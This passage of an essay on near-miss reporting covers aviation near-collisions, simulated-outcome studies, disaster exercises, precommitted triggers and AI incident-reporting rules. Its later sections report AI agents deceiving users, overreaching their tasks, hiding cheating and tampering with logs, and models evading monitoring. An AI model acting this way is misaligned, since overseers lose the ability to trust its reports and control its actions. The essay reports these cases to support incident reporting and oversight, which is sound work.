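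Different records of the same kind of event can show opposite trends. Near-collision reports to the FAA rose by 124% between 1983 and 1987, while those to NASA fell by 17.6%. A federal commission could not determine which was more reliable, according to the personal website Dr. SETI's Starship. NASA later tried to measure rates by surveying pilots, but the National Academies found that many answers were implausibly high and that the sample included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft. In *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, Wood (2009) reported the conclusion that the survey should not be used to measure rates or trends.

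A record of near-misses also helps prevent accidents only if someone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA's database already contained 30 near-collisions at the airport, according to KAXE's *FAA data shows 30 near misses at Reagan Airport* (2025), and a former FAA safety director said that the military helicopter routes there made such events more likely. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, later found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. Applied to Reagan, the NRC's method would have estimated how likely each of the 30 was to end in a collision, and a few high scores might have been harder to ignore than a list.

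### Simulated experience

If people trust what they have seen more than what they have read, one remedy is to show them enough outcomes to include the rare ones. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer gave people well-known probability puzzles and let them watch simulated results. Even participants with statistical training answered more accurately when they relied on the simulation than on the description.

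Most later tests of the idea concern investment. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) built a "risk tool" that let people sample a fund's possible returns and then displayed the full range. People who used it put more money into the risky fund. But they drew only 14.5 returns on average before seeing the full range, too few to learn how often rare losses occur.

Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2014), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, corrected this by requiring 130 draws. In their main experiment, 105 students read about five investments and chose one, then sampled the returns and chose again. Each draw had a 9.4% chance of showing a loss of more than 20% on the underlying share index, so a perfectly representative sample would include 12 such losses. Three quarters of the students saw between 8 and 16. After sampling, 35.2% of all the students switched to a riskier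 investment and 16.2% to a safer one. The students also judged the probabilities better and, on average, did not regret taking more risk.

Simulation therefore doesn't always make people more careful. These students may have feared losses too much at the start, in which case seeing the risk more accurately should have made them bolder. An official who overestimates the danger of a flood might reasonably relax in the same way.

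Simulating rare catastrophes also takes far more draws. With a 1% annual hazard, someone who sees 130 simulated years still has a 27% chance of seeing no disaster. A computer could run through 1,000 years in a few minutes and show about ten disasters. But it can only reproduce the hazard its programmers assumed, and an official who watched ten disasters might forget that the 1% was an estimate.

Emily Haisley, one of the risk tool's inventors, offers a simpler substitute in an interview with FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing. Investors can ask in advance how many quarters of losses to expect. Likewise, a new minister could write down that a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 96% chance of not happening in four years. If those years pass quietly, the note would be a reminder that this was always the likely result.

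### Exercises and overreaction

Governments more often use exercises, which take officials through one disaster in detail. In 2004, the Hurricane Pam exercise had officials work through a flood of New Orleans, a year before the city flooded. Exercises can also test equipment and plans that go unused in a quiet year. However, someone must have the money and authority to fix the problems an exercise reveals, as Britain's experience before COVID-19 showed.

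A vivid exercise could make officials overreact, because the disaster always happens in the exercise. Reinhardt found that people respond more strongly to imaginary hurricanes than to real ones, which gives some reason for concern. Suppose a flood would cost $1 billion and a barrier would halve its annual chance. If the true chance is 1% a year, the barrier is worth $5 million a year. An official who leaves an exercise feeling that the chance is 5% would pay up to $25 million a year, perhaps taking the extra money from protection against something more likely.

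There is less evidence that recent simulated outcomes sway people when each outcome appears about as often as it is likely to occur. Bradbury and colleagues checked whether the last 5, 10 or 20 returns a student had drawn were related to the final choice, and found no significant relation. But a bad year for a share index is much less frightening than a film of a drowned city, so the result may not apply to disaster exercises. Organizers could at least begin an exercise by stating how likely the scenario is and showing some years in which it doesn't occur.

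### Rules fixed before the quiet years

An organization's standards can slip even if everyone in it understands the odds. One protection is to decide which events will trigger which response before anyone has grown used to those events. International health rules already do this in part by requiring governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time, however mild the outbreaks seem.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes something similar for advanced AI. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans with a public authority, stating what they would do in particular scenarios and what resources they would commit. They might also post a bond and forfeit it if one of those scenarios occurred and they failed to act.

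Such rules can be weak when the people they bind can change them. The manager of the shuttle's boosters, for example, could waive his own launch constraint. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs decide all such waivers. AI companies have so far set most of their own triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

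Independence doesn't guarantee vigilance either. The NRC doesn't run power plants, and its leaders have insisted that the precursor programme stay independent of licensing. Yet according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the agency overruled its own staff's safety concerns and let Davis-Besse postpone an inspection in the months before the discovery there.

Who bears the burden of proof also matters. One Thiokol engineer told the Rogers Commission that on the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers felt they had to prove the shuttle unsafe, although they normally had to prove it safe. When evidence is thin, whoever has to supply the proof usually loses. Twenty-four flights without a loss couldn't prove the shuttle dangerous, but they also fell far short of proving it safe, because at 95% confidence they ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight.

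Placing the burden of proof on those who want to proceed has a drawback. No new reactor or medicine has a quiet record long enough to prove it is safe, so regulators also have to accept tests and models, which can be wrong, as happened at Davis-Besse.

Fixed responses also have drawbacks. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, and that monitoring of warning indicators dwindles to occasional check-ins unless someone keeps funding it. Companies also resist detailed triggers because these limit their flexibility in competing with rivals.

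Fixed rules can also become outdated. The NRC changed its threshold in 1988 so that analysts would stop spending time on routine reactor shutdowns. A sensible revision like this can look much like the drift at NASA, since both relax a standard after years without a disaster. But the NRC had calculated that routine shutdowns carried little risk, whereas NASA relied heavily on the shuttle having come back. A fixed rule could allow for sensible revisions by permitting changes at set dates, and only on evidence other than the quiet record.

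### AI incident-reporting rules

Until recently, AI companies decided for themselves which incidents to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents count only if they have already caused harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

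The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by harm to people, property, infrastructure or legal rights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days and counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, as a serious incident in itself.

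| Event in which nobody is hurt | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | Reportable if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Not reportable unless it leads to a listed harm |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Not reportable | Reportable within five days under the code |
| A chatbot's mistake almost causes a military clash | Not reportable | Not reportable, since the Act exempts military use |

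The rules therefore cover some near-misses but leave out many. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their cheating from OpenAI, which comes close to California's exception. But the test was meant to measure hacking, and a company could argue either way about whether it was "designed to elicit" deception. A developer must first decide whether its own near-miss shows a higher risk of catastrophe, and near-misses tend to distort that judgment.

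California law requires the state's emergency office to publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. More efficient models may fall below that threshold, so the law also requires another state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

### Lists of AI incidents

METR's broader list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

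As with the aviation reports, the number of cases is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and only three from OpenAI's. The difference probably reflects how much each company discloses rather than how its agents behave. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

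None of the agents in the 44 listed cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That was reassuring about those cases, but it was also a quiet record, and the agents in the July break-in did interfere with logs to hide what they had done.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an AI agent's misbehavior into flaws in the system, such as in its training; conditions around it, such as a web page with hidden instructions; and errors in the agent's own reasoning. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, details of the tools it used, and access to the system, not just a public description. Voluntary databases usually lack the most useful material, such as the agent's written reasoning, because it can be sensitive.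 Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep these records and give them to investigators on request.

Their framework also covers what the OECD calls an AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. Reporting laws that used this definition would cover near-misses, but "plausibly" could also include an enormous number of trivial events. The NRC handles a similar problem with its screening criteria and its threshold of 1 in a million. Nobody has comparable models of how an AI incident might grow into a catastrophe, so an AI regulator would have to start with rougher categories.

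The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed five levels of severity for signs that people are losing control of AI. IST's *Q&A* (2026) says that such a loss would probably be gradual, and that people often dismiss early signs in everyday products as "glitches". At level 3, several signs may appear together, but people can still reverse the problem. At level 4, they start to lose that ability, and the system may be hiding what it does or working against its safeguards.

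Fixed levels could make it harder for officials to treat each incident as normal because it is only slightly worse than the last. But the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people could still regain control, and they may not know that until they try. Officials who have shut down every misbehaving system so far will be inclined to assume they could.
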